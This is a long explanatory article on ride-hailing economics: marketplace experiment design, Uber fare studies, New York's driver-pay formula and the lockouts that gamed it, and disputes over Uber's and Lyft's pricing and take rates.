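Platforms usually randomise people on one side of the market, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation*. Experimenters often choose the larger side because they expect a larger sample to give more precise estimates. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, argue that they should choose the smaller side.

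Suppose 100 customers are looking at 10,000 rooms, and each will book one. The platform tests a new photo layout on half of the rooms, and 70 customers book a room with the new layout while 30 book one with the old. The test shows a gain of 133 percent, but a full launch would still bring 100 bookings. If the platform instead shows the new layout to half of the customers, the test correctly shows no effect. Every customer in both groups books a room, because with so many rooms they seldom compete for the same one.

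Randomising the rooms doesn't add much precision either, because there are only 100 bookings to learn from. Johari and Murthy prove that as a market becomes more lopsided, randomising the smaller side removes most of the interference and, under fairly mild conditions, gives precision of at least the same order as randomising the larger side.

The proof doesn't cover customers who all want the same few rooms, or a market with similar numbers on both sides. It also assumes that customers choose for themselves, whereas a ride-hailing platform assigns the driver. Which side is smaller can also change during the day, with too few riders in mid-morning and too few drivers at 6 p.m.

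A test can also hide a real effect if the company measures the side of the market it didn't randomise. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) gives the example of a job site that tests a feature on half of its job seekers. Every employer receives applications from both halves, so no employer is exposed to only one version, and comparing employers will show no effect, whatever the feature does.

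### Uber fare rises that stopped raising hourly pay

A test that keeps its groups apart can still mislead if it ends before the market has adjusted. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied what happened after Uber changed its basic fares, using data from 36 American cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed the fare several times in every city, usually by changing the per-mile and per-minute rates together. The researchers compared cities where the fare had changed with cities where it hadn't, controlling for lasting differences between cities, nationwide changes each week and each city's own trend.

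In the first week after a 10 percent fare rise, drivers earned about 6 percent more an hour. By the eighth week the gain had fallen to about 1 percent. The estimated long-run gain was 0.7 percent, which could not be distinguished from zero.

The higher fare led drivers to work more hours, while passengers spent about 2.5 percent less time in Uber cars. Drivers therefore spent more of their time idle, and utilization fell by about 7 percent. Average surge pricing also fell by about 2 percent because demand exceeded supply less often.

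These changes almost cancel the fare rise. Suppose a driver earns $40 for each hour with passengers and has passengers half of the time, for an average of $20 an hour. A 10 percent higher fare with 2 percent less surge raises the $40 to $43.12. If utilization falls by 7 percent, from 50 to 46.5 percent, the driver makes

0.465 × $43.12 ≈ $20.05 an hour

In a one-week test, higher fares would have appeared to raise hourly pay, and Uber could have announced a success. The fare rise did bring a lasting drop in waits of about 6 percent, because more idle cars were nearby. But the researchers conclude that passengers probably lost more from the higher price than they gained from shorter waits. They think drivers were probably somewhat better off, because drivers chose to work more hours.

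A longer test on individual drivers wouldn't have solved the problem. If Uber had raised pay per trip by 10 percent for half of its drivers, some of them would have worked longer hours, leaving fewer trips per hour for everyone. Both groups would have lost about the same share of their trips because they were waiting for the same requests. The better-paid drivers would have stayed about 10 percent ahead however long the test ran, even as both groups' hourly earnings fell. An hourly switchback would also have missed the change, because drivers took weeks to adjust.

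That leaves comparisons of whole cities over months, which are imprecise because there are few cities. Uber also chose when and where to change fares. The researchers say it mainly considered utilization, which they could observe, and they found no sign that earnings were already changing before fares did. Fare cuts had similar effects in reverse, which implies that Uber's large cuts in January 2015 and January 2016 did little lasting damage to hourly pay. This conclusion suits Uber, where Hall and Knoepfle worked and held shares. The main earnings figures leave out fuel and wear on the car. Subtracting estimated costs gave a similar but much less precise result.

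### Predicting the long run from a short test

Companies don't want to wait months for every result, so researchers have looked for early signs of long-term effects. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term outcomes into a "surrogate index" that predicts the long-term outcome. This works only if the short-term outcomes capture every way the change affects the long-term outcome.

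In Uber's case, first-week earnings would fail this test because they don't show that drivers are about to work more hours. Adding hours and idle time to the index would help, but Uber would also need records of earlier changes that affected whole cities. Data on individual drivers would be misleading, because one driver who works ten extra hours has almost no effect on how long everyone else waits for a request.

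Lyft has been working on the same problem. sysdesign-wiki's *Lyft — Beyond A/B Testing* (2026) summarises a March 2026 engineering post on decisions such as how to split an incentive budget between drivers and riders. Lyft first estimates how a policy changes the number of bad experiences people have, and then how those experiences affect their later behaviour. It uses switchbacks to check the first step. According to sysdesign-wiki, Lyft's post describes only the method, not how accurate its forecasts have been.

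## New York's driver pay formula and the Uber and Lyft lockouts

Longer waits cancelled most of what drivers gained from Uber's fare rises. New York City's minimum-pay rule addresses waiting directly by requiring companies to pay more for each trip when drivers as a group spend less of their time with passengers. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses drivers and vehicles, brought the rule into force in February 2019. The rule now covers two companies, Uber and Lyft, which found a way around the objective the commission had chosen.

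### How the formula pays for waiting

The Commission starts with a rate per mile, to cover the costs of the car, and a rate per minute, to pay for the driver's time. It then divides both by the utilization rate, which the original rule measured by time alone, for all drivers together:

minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) / utilization rate

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* for the 2025 version of the rule gives an example. If drivers are logged in for two million hours and have passengers for one million, utilization is 50 percent, and a trip that would pay $20 at the basic rates pays $40. A driver who has passengers half the time then earns as much in an hour as the basic rates would pay for a full hour with passengers.

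Without such a rule, extra drivers shorten riders' waits and cost a platform little, because drivers aren't paid for the time between rides. The formula makes idle drivers expensive for the company. James Parrott and Michael Reich, the economists the Commission hired to evaluate its plan, expected the companies to respond mainly by taking on fewer new drivers. In their 2018 report, they suggested that companies could also line up a driver's next ride before the current one ended, or promote shared rides, which combine several passengers' trips to keep someone in the car for longer.

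### A pay cut of 9 percent at the threshold

The Commission began with a utilization rate of 58 percent, which it had estimated from limited data supplied by the companies. Under a later version of the rule, it calculated the industry's actual rate each January for the previous calendar year. If that rate was at least 53 percent, the formula still used 58 percent for the coming year; otherwise, it switched to the actual rate in March.

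| Actual rate last year | Rate in the formula | Minimum for a trip with $20 basic pay |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | $34.48 |
| 53% | 58% | $34.48 |
| 52.9% | 52.9% | $37.81 |
| 50% | 50% | $40.00 |

A rise from 52.9 to 53 percent therefore cut the required pay by about 9 percent. If utilization stayed at 53 percent, the formula treated drivers as busier than they were, and a driver on minimum rates earned 53/58, or 91 percent, of the intended hourly amount.

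The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 56 percent and lowered it to 53 in March 2023, according to *NYC Uber & Lyft Utilization Rates Rapidly Declining. Lockouts Soon?* in the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (2023). The lower threshold was easier to meet but made the drop in pay larger. If the threshold had been 56 percent and the rest of the rule unchanged, crossing it would have cut pay by less than 4 percent.

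*Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (Hines, 2026) reports that Uber and Lyft completed about 239 million trips in New York in 2024. At that year's rates, the minimum driver pay for the Commission's sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes was about $27.70. If that trip was typical and the companies paid the minimum, finishing a year with utilization at 52.9 percent instead of 53 would have cost them roughly $640 million over the following year. But if utilization was 52.5 percent, they could have raised it to 53 by removing less than 1 percent of drivers' logged-in time from the record.

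### What a lockout changes in the record

Suppose drivers are logged in for 1,000 hours and have passengers for 520 of them. The companies can raise that share from 52 to 53 percent in several ways.

| Companies' response | Hours logged in | Hours with passengers | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 520 | 52% |
| More trips for the same drivers | 1,000 | 530 | 53% |
| Fewer new drivers | 981 | 520 | 53% |
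| Lockouts | 981 | 520 | 53% |

A lockout raises the utilization rate by removing idle hours from the total, without giving any driver another trip. Hiring fewer drivers has the same effect on the rate, so nobody can tell the two apart from the rate alone. Lockouts are much harder on drivers, though, because a locked-out driver may already have rented a car for the job, unlike someone Uber never took on. The time that driver spends waiting for the app to reopen no longer counts toward the rate.

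The Commission concluded that lockouts reduce drivers' income because many drivers work fewer hours. This is clearly true of the drivers who are locked out. Drivers as a group may lose little on the day of a lockout if other drivers pick up the trips, but all of them lose income the following year if the lockouts lower minimum pay.

Lockouts work much better when both companies use them. A driver locked out of Uber can log in to Lyft and wait there, so the industry's utilization rate hardly changes and Lyft has too many drivers. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* warns of a "race to the bottom" in which one company's lockouts push the other to follow. This could happen without any agreement between the companies, but in January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether they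 had made one.

### The evidence from 2019 and 2024

The Commission counts at least two rounds of lockouts, in 2019 and 2024. For the 2019 round, it cites a Vice article about Uber drivers sleeping in their cars. The 2024 round has a much fuller public record.

In November 2023, AutoMarketplace warned that utilization was falling fast and that lockouts could return. Uber began them in May 2024 and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. That June, Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024) reported that some drivers said their wages had fallen by as much as half. At the end of July, the city dropped a threat of new pay rules after the companies agreed to limit the lockouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024). Uber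 was still locking drivers out in early September, according to the headline of Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024).

Only the company and the driver know when a lockout happens, so Bloomberg News asked drivers for screenshots as proof. Leon Yin, one of its reporters, describes the method in GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts*. The team built an automated tipline on WhatsApp and promoted it on drivers' forums and with fliers in a car park near John F. Kennedy airport. Over three weeks from mid-August 2024, nearly 900 drivers, about 1 percent of those registered in the city, sent more than 7,300 screenshots. The reporters checked the company, date and time on each one and discarded those they couldn't confirm. They also collected surge prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes.

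The screenshots showed lockouts at almost every hour of every day. Uber had locked out 81 drivers during periods when it had guaranteed them access. More than 430 lockouts took place near an area with surge pricing, and in nearly half of these cases the surge then rose. Bloomberg estimated, using a model based on six months of trip data, that each company had withheld millions of dollars in wages.

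Drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to send screenshots, so the sample can't show what share of drivers Uber and Lyft locked out, or for how long. The screenshots are good evidence that lockouts also happened outside quiet periods, contrary to what the companies had first suggested. The surge figures are harder to interpret, because taking drivers offline can raise a surge, as the drivers at Reagan National knew, but a surge that has already begun may keep rising even if no drivers are taken offline.

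In September 2024, Brad Lander, the city comptroller, who had sponsored the 2018 pay law, asked the Commission for its raw data. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024) mentions "serious concerns" about inflated rates but adds "if true" and does not find that the rates were inflated. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024), released in October, Lander and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, accused the companies of manipulating the rate and warned that this could cost drivers over $1 billion a year. On the rough figures above, a loss that large would require a true utilization rate of about 50 percent, compared with the 53.3 percent the Commission measured in the year before the lockouts.

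The Commission agreed that the companies had manipulated the rate. David Do, then the Commission's chair, told the City Council in March 2025 that Uber and Lyft had used lockouts to inflate utilization, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025). The final rule refers to the companies' "manipulation of driver availability data."

The companies apparently met the target. In March 2025 the Commission raised only the per-minute rate, for inflation, and seems to have kept 58 percent in the formula, as it would if the industry had finished 2024 at 53 percent or more. It is uncertain whether the companies would have met the target without the lockouts. Utilization averaged 53.3 percent from May 2023 to April 2024, already just above the threshold, but it had been falling during part of that time.

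The designers had also expected shared rides to grow, but these rides fell by about 95 percent after February 2019. The pandemic probably explains some of the drop, since NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission notices show that shared rides could resume only in June 2021. But shared rides had not recovered by 2025, and a company has less reason to promote them if it can raise utilization with lockouts.

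### Uber's and Lyft's defence

Neither company denied the lockouts. "We agree that lockouts are horrible," an Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg, adding that the rule left Uber to choose between restricting access when demand was low and removing drivers altogether. A Lyft spokesperson told the news site City Limits that the formula "forces rideshare companies to limit when drivers can earn."

Part of this argument is sound. Higher pay per trip leads to more driving and more waiting. When utilization falls below the threshold, New York's formula raises pay again, which attracts still more drivers, so somebody has to limit their number. Parrott and Reich expected the companies to do this by hiring less, which affects people who haven't started driving. According to the Commission, the companies instead kept adding drivers for years and then rationed access among people who already depended on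 the work.

The companies did eventually restrict hiring. Uber told City Limits that it had stopped taking on new drivers, and Lyft had a waiting list.

The city may also have added to the surplus. In October 2023 the Commission began accepting applications for electric-vehicle licences, although it had limited the number of for-hire vehicles since 2018. The trade podcast The Rideshare Guy says the city released 10,000 licences and that widespread lockouts followed. The Commission soon paused new applications because of a lawsuit by the drivers' union. Extra licences allow more cars on the road at once, but they don't necessarily add drivers, since many drivers rent cars that are already licensed.

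The claim that lockouts were a response to low demand is weaker. It doesn't fit Bloomberg's screenshots, and the rule gave companies no special reason to lock drivers out during quiet periods. The formula used an annual average, so removing an hour of waiting at 6 p.m. on a Friday raised the rate as much as removing one at 4 a.m.

### The 2025 rule, part by part

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission adopted a new rule on June 25, 2025, effective August 1, according to *Van Hailin'*, its report on outreach to drivers. The formula now uses fixed utilization rates. The rate for per-minute pay is 53.3 percent, the average for the most recent 12 months without lockouts. Using those months had the same effect as discarding the lockout data, which the drivers' union had asked the Commission to do.

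For the per-mile part, the Commission uses 68.5 percent, the share of miles driven with passengers. This is higher than the share of time spent with passengers because drivers can park while they wait. The old formula, which divided both parts by 58 percent, paid too much for empty miles and too little for waiting.

The minimum per minute rose by 13 percent from its 2024 level, to about 66 cents, while the minimum per mile fell by 9 percent, to about $1.24. These figures include increases for inflation and drivers' costs. Only trips that average more than about 38 miles an hour pay less than before, and few trips in New York are that fast. The minimum for the sample trip rose by 5 percent, to $29.07. The Commission first proposed a 6.1 percent rise, but it reduced the per-mile rate in response to Uber and Lyft's argument that drivers' old cars keep some resale value.

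The Commission also stopped recalculating the rate each January. It will publish the actual rates but change the fixed ones only through rulemaking, with public comment. So a company that eliminates drivers' waiting time in October can no longer expect an automatic cut in their pay in March.

Two other provisions restrict lockouts directly. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day, much as New York retailers must give workers notice of their shifts. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours, and the period restarts after eight hours offline. Most drivers work less than 12 hours a day, but they often split those hours between the morning and evening rush, and a 16-hour period usually covers both. Uber objected that the requirement could conflict with the city's daily limit of 12 hours of trips.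 The Commission replied that companies may still log off a driver who reaches that limit.

Each violation carries a $500 fine. The screenshots Bloomberg collected covered three weeks and 1 percent of the city's drivers. If every screenshot showed a separate violation, the fines would have totaled $3.65 million.

Companies still have some ways to limit access. With three days' notice, they can keep drivers off the app for a whole day. They can also act without notice against drivers who break the companies' own policies, for example by declining or cancelling too many trips. New reporting duties should make abuse easier to find. While a driver is available, the company must record the car's position, status and distance travelled at least once a minute. When a driver goes offline or can't log in, the company must report the time and the reason. "Supply management" is one of the listed reasons.

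Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* quotes Uber's Josh Gold as saying that the previous rules had created perverse incentives. Lyft opposed the new rule, arguing that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave too many drivers, some of whom it might have to remove. The Commission replied that it had heard such warnings since it adopted the first pay rules but had not seen sufficient evidence for them, and that the companies could adjust their commission instead.

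### What a fixed rate no longer rewards

The Commission's fixed rate removed the companies' reward for lockouts, but it also removed their reward for keeping drivers busy. Companies that let utilization fall below 53 percent no longer have to pay more per trip the following year, as they did under the old formula. Suppose Uber and Lyft take on so many drivers that utilization falls to 45 percent. Riders get shorter waits, but the minimum for each trip stays the same, so the per-minute part of the formula gives drivers only 45/53.3, or 84 percent, of the intended hourly amount until the Commission changes the rate.

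In December 2025, Uber was again admitting newly licensed drivers, from a waitlist of roughly 10,000, according to the newsletter AutoMarketplace (2025) in *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise*. The newsletter called this controversial because thousands of drivers were already short of work. But Uber and Lyft trips had risen by 6.4 percent in a year, so Uber may have needed more drivers regardless of the pay formula.

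With the new data, the Commission could instead count locked-out time as waiting and keep adjusting the rate every year, without a threshold. In the example above, the 19 hours of lockouts would go back into the total, and utilization would stay at 52 percent. Companies would again save money by keeping drivers busy, but not by locking them out. But a driver who can't log in may have gone home, so the Commission would have to decide how many of the locked-out hours were working time.

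With fixed rates, much depends on how soon the Commission responds to market changes. In November 2026 it still lacked a full board. *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced three nominees, subject to City Council approval. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the drivers' union, said the Commission could not use its authority over the companies without a full board.

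If the companies expect the Commission to base its next rates on recent data, they still have some reason to raise utilization, either by adding trips or by locking drivers out. The incentive is weaker than before because the Commission can examine why drivers lost access each time and exclude data from any period it distrusts.

### Lockouts, waiting and pay through 2026

Uber stopped its lockouts in early September 2024 and Lyft stopped later, according to GIJN. Uber stopped almost 11 months before the new rule took effect, perhaps because of the publicity or the prospect of stricter rules. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* describes lockouts as a past practice but gives no count of lockouts since August 2025. AutoMarketplace's outline of an interview with Do, by then the Commission's former chair, refers to "the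 fix that ended lockouts."

The companies and the city are now in court over the permanent removal of drivers, which Uber had named as the alternative to lockouts. A new city law bars the companies from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. Uber and Lyft sued in June 2026, arguing that the law would force them to keep dangerous drivers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). A district court blocked the law, and Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block.

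Drivers' time without passengers had fallen slightly by September 2025. *NYC TLC Market Update* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) put the industry's utilization for the year to date at 54.8 percent, with Uber at 55.5 percent and Lyft at 53.2 percent. At the industry rate, drivers spent about 50 minutes waiting or driving to pickups for every hour with passengers, compared with 53 minutes in the year before the lockouts. Most of this period came before the new rule, and all of it came before the report that Uber was admitting drivers from its waitlist.

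Passengers' average wait for a car rose from 4.8 minutes in January 2025 to 5.4 minutes a year later. Waits normally get shorter when more drivers are idle, so there was little sign by then of a growing surplus of idle drivers.

Minimum pay has continued to rise. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026) set the rates from March 2026 at $1.283 a mile and 68.1 cents a minute for an ordinary car, so the sample trip now pays at least $30.05. Drivers' median weekly earnings before expenses ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 between February 2025 and January 2026, much the same range as in earlier years since 2021, though the Commission saw a modest increase after the new rule.

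Hines told the City Council in March 2026 that full-time Uber and Lyft drivers had median pay of about $61 an hour before taxes and expenses, up from $46 in 2019. It is unclear from the testimony whether an hour includes waiting. At the minimum rates, an hour of driving passengers at the speed of the sample trip paid about $46 in 2019 and pays about $60 now, so Hines's figures probably cover only time with passengers. If so, at 54.8 percent utilization, $61 comes to about $33 for each hour a driver is logged in.

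## Uber's trip-by-trip fares and pay, and the dispute over whose goal counts

In many American cities, Uber no longer posts drivers' rates per mile and per minute, and instead makes a separate offer for each trip. Drivers there can't check a payment against set rates, as New York drivers can with the rates their city sets. Uber also sets the rider's fare separately, so its share of the fare changes from trip to trip. Critics accuse Uber of using this system to charge riders more and pay drivers less. Even if they are right, the algorithm may not have failed, because that depends on what Uber built it to do.

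### How fares and pay came apart

Uber originally charged riders for a trip's time and distance and kept a fixed percentage, at first 20 and later 25 percent in Britain. In 2016 it began showing American riders a fare in advance while still paying drivers for the time and distance they drove. *Here's Why Uber Sometimes Pockets Extra Money From Rides* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) described how the company could profit when the advance fare didn't match the actual time and distance. Uber later defined its fee as whatever the rider pays minus what the driver earns.

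In 2021 Uber started replacing drivers' rates too, with an "upfront fare" that a driver sees before accepting. The Markup (2022) reported on its use in 24 American cities, and London got a similar system in early 2023. The platform's share of each trip is now

(rider's fare − driver's pay) / rider's fare

This share can vary for good reasons. Suppose two trips each take 20 minutes. After a trip downtown, the driver gets another request in 3 minutes, but after a trip to a distant suburb the wait is 20 minutes. At 60 cents a minute, each trip pays $12. Counting the wait, the driver earns $31 an hour for going downtown and $18 for going to the suburb, so drivers avoid the suburb. If Uber instead pays $8.76 for the downtown trip and $15.24 for the suburban one, the total is the same and both trips earn the driver about $23 an hour. If the rider's fare is $16 for either trip, Uber's share changes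 from 25 percent of each fare to about 45 percent for the downtown trip and 5 percent for the suburban one.

Uber gave much the same reason for the change when it told British drivers that it wanted to balance how attractive different trips were. It also says that drivers' pay under upfront fares depends partly on how busy the destination is and how likely they are to get another trip quickly. A high Uber share on a single trip is therefore not evidence of unfairness. But without a fixed percentage, Uber could also raise both fares to $20 and pay the drivers no more.

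Upfront offers also give drivers more information. In most American cities, drivers see the pay, the pickup and drop-off locations and estimated travel time, and Uber says they can decline without penalty. According to Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025), drivers typically keep the full amount if they find a shorter route, and get more if unexpected traffic makes the trip much longer. A driver can judge whether a trip is worth taking, which was often impossible when Uber hid the destination. But the offer doesn't show what the rider is paying, and in Britain Uber bars drivers from asking.

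### Prices that depend on the trip and prices that depend on the person

Uber and Lyft both say that a rider's fare before discounts depends on the trip and market conditions, including factors such as distance, traffic, demand and nearby drivers. Sid Patil, who runs Lyft's marketplace, says in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing* (2026) that riders with the same pickup and destination at the same moment see the same upfront price. Uber says in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that it does not use phone battery levels, riders' individual behaviour or customer segments to set fares.

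Both companies do personalise discounts, for example to win back someone who hasn't ridden for a while, so two riders with the same starting fare can pay different amounts.

It is less clear how much drivers' pay depends on the individual driver. The four pricing principles in Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) cover only consumer prices. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Uber "does not personalize fares for drivers or riders." But Uber's chief executive had told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver."

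Both statements could be true if Uber uses drivers' behaviour to decide which trips to offer them but not to set the pay for each trip. Two drivers could then earn different amounts an hour without Uber offering them different pay for the same trip. Uber has published lists of inputs, but not how much each one counts or what quantity the pricing algorithm maximises.

### What 258 British drivers' records show

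The most detailed independent evidence on pay comes from Britain, where people have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, to analyse the records of 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They compared hourly pay in the years before and after the new pricing, adjusting for inflation but not for drivers' costs.

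| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only trips and driving to pickups | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the top row by the bottom one suggests that drivers were busy for about 60 percent of their available time before the change and 53 percent after it. Most of the drop in pay therefore came from longer waits. The new pricing could have caused some of the waiting, for instance if higher fares put riders off, but drivers in the study also complained about an influx of new drivers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge they can't isolate the pricing's effect. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less an hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

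Uber had said its share remained stable, and the records partly support this. The mean share per trip stayed at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent. On some trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, and on others it kept over half the fare. One driver said a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, so averaging the percentages from each trip understates its share of the total. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, the average is 25 percent, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34 percent. Uber tells drivers to calculate a weekly figure by dividing its total fee by total customer payments, which would avoid this problem.

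Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept for each hour a driver was busy, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. This probably overstates the effect of the new pricing. The earlier period runs from January 2020 to February 2022, and they say Uber's commission was only 20 percent until 2021. They also don't mention adjusting either figure for inflation.

The researchers then tested how well a model could predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips did far worse on 2023 trips than guessing the average. Drivers' knowledge of what a trip should pay had probably become much less useful too. But a model trained on 2023 trips explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024, so the new system also has regular patterns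 that drivers could learn. Pay can therefore depend only to a limited extent on the individual driver, unless some of those details describe the driver.

The volunteers were a small fraction of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer.

### Twenty-nine prices for one ride

For *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check fares on 30 American routes in March and April 2026, half on Uber and half on Lyft. Volunteers generally checked each route within six minutes of one another. The median gap between a route's lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4 percent. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices. Consumer Reports first put the median at 49.8 percent, but corrected it after Uber pointed out errors, including a volunteer who had looked up reserved trips.

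In some of the published examples, discounts account for most of the gap in fares. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded Uber fares at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, the fares ranged from about $55 to $60, a gap of 9 percent. After discounts, they ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38 percent. In Atlanta, Lyft's main starting fares differed by 16 percent, while the final prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

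The companies attribute the differences in starting fares to market conditions. Uber points out that the app holds a fare for a while, so two screenshots taken in the same minute can show prices set at different moments. Phones side by side can also report slightly different locations. In the partial data Uber received, more than 80 percent of fares before discounts were within 5 percent of the route's median. Both companies also say that dozens of people checking one route can look like a jump in demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who audited their pricing for San Francisco, doubts that so few people could have had such a large effect.

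Consumer Reports didn't control for driver supply or routing, and it doesn't dispute the companies' claim that starting fares aren't personalised. In a smaller CBS News test in Los Angeles, fares for the same ride often differed by only a few cents, which supports the companies. Patil also cites a study of New York fares, NBER's *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* (2026), in which Uber's and Lyft's prices for identical trips differed by $3.50 on average, on rides costing about $25. Because the study compares two companies, it can't show whether either one charges two riders differently.

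A repeated test could show whether fares depend on the person as well as the trip. Researchers could have ten accounts check 50 routes, each at the same second and from the same spot, swapping phones each time, and compare the fares before discounts. If the fares differ only because of timing and location errors, each account should get the highest fare on about five routes. If one account gets it on 30, Uber is probably personalizing that account's fares.

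Consumer Reports also classed 12.4 percent of advertised discounts as fake. One Uber rider in Florida saw $65.95 next to a crossed-out $82.08, while 40 others on the route saw almost exactly $65.95. Uber says the banner above this fare, "Fares lower than usual," compares it with past fares and doesn't advertise a discount. That would explain why the prices were nearly identical. But many riders would reasonably take a crossed-out price to mean they were getting a special deal.

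### Half the fare, or a fifth

*Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, July 2026) reports on two research teams studying algorithmic pay, the Oxford group and one led by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. Sherman analysed about 50,000 trips by three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Uber took 15 to 20 percent of their fares in the early years. Its share rose sharply in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' pay, and again after upfront pricing arrived in 2022. Sherman concludes that it has now passed 50 percent in many cities. *FairFare* (2025) pooled data from American drivers between 2017 and August 2024 and found an average share of 30 percent over that period.

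Uber says it keeps around 20 percent of fares in the United States. Much of the disagreement is about insurance, which Uber subtracts before calculating its share. It says insurance took 31 percent of an average fare in California in December 2025. At that rate, if a Californian rider pays $100 and the driver gets $50, insurance takes $31 and Uber has $19 left. Uber's share is then 50 percent by Sherman's method and 19 percent by its own. The Drive's *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* reports a separate study that also found insurance to be a large cost.

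Insurance explains less in the states where Sherman's three drivers worked. By Uber's figures, insurance accounted for 15 percent of the average fare in Texas and 17 percent in Florida. Subtracting that from a 50 percent share leaves about a third of the fare, well above 20 percent. However, three drivers may not be typical, and Uber's 20 percent figure is a national average.

Sherman also looked at 100 nearly identical trips that one driver made between Ithaca and Syracuse airport in New York State. Consumer Watchdog reports that Uber's estimated insurance and operating expenses ranged from $13.75 to $50 a trip. The rider's fare and the driver's pay explained the variation, while the day, hour and type of service didn't. Sellers concludes that the algorithm is "pricing workers" instead of risk. A simpler explanation is that Uber spreads its costs across trips according to how much money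 is left after it pays the driver. If so, we can learn little from the expense line about what a particular trip cost Uber, and nothing about how Uber chose the driver's pay. In Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, Uber attributes such variation to distance, duration, location, time of day and weather.

Consumer Reports ran a test in Portland, Oregon, matching volunteer riders with drivers waiting nearby, and found that the companies kept 43 to 49.5 percent of the fare. Uber objects that a driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the pickup, which was close to zero in this test, while the rider's fare is fixed before the match. Such short pickups would inflate Uber's share. But Princeton researchers who analysed other Oregon trips for Consumer Reports found similar averages, 44 percent for Uber and 52 percent for Lyft.

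Patil says Lyft's fee averages about 14 percent of what passengers pay. Lyft caps the fee at 30 percent and refunds drivers if it takes more in a month. The cap excludes insurance and government charges, so a driver can get less than 70 percent of the fare without Lyft exceeding the cap.

Drivers' pay can rise even when their share of fares falls. Consumer Reports cites figures from Gridwise, an app for drivers, showing that riders' prices rose 9.6 percent in 2025, while drivers' hourly pay rose 3.6 percent, slightly more than inflation. NELP (2025), an advocacy group, reports that drivers' average weekly earnings on Uber fell from $531 in 2023 to $513 in 2024, though drivers may have worked fewer hours.

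### Records from the Massachusetts lawsuit

The companies' internal records could settle more of this dispute than any outside sample. David Weil, an economist at Brandeis University, saw some of them as lead expert witness for the Massachusetts Attorney General, who sued Uber and Lyft over whether their drivers were employees. In *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility*, Weil (2026) argues that the flexibility the companies promote serves their own interests, not the drivers'. He had access to evidence the state had gathered over several years, but the article includes only what was already public from the trial. Weil is better informed than most critics, but he was a witness for one side, and readers can't check the underlying records.

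The two sides disagreed about what the pricing algorithm is for. According to CommonWealth Beacon, Weil testified that Uber and Lyft sell their own branded service, since riders request the company and not a particular driver. On that view, drivers' pay is a cost of production, which a company normally tries to keep down. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Executive Says App Is a Service for Drivers, Not Employer* (2024) reports that Chad Dobbs, Uber's director of US city operations, testified that pricing and matching are services Uber provides to drivers. If so, drivers are also Uber's customers, and a pricing algorithm that lowers their earnings serves them badly.

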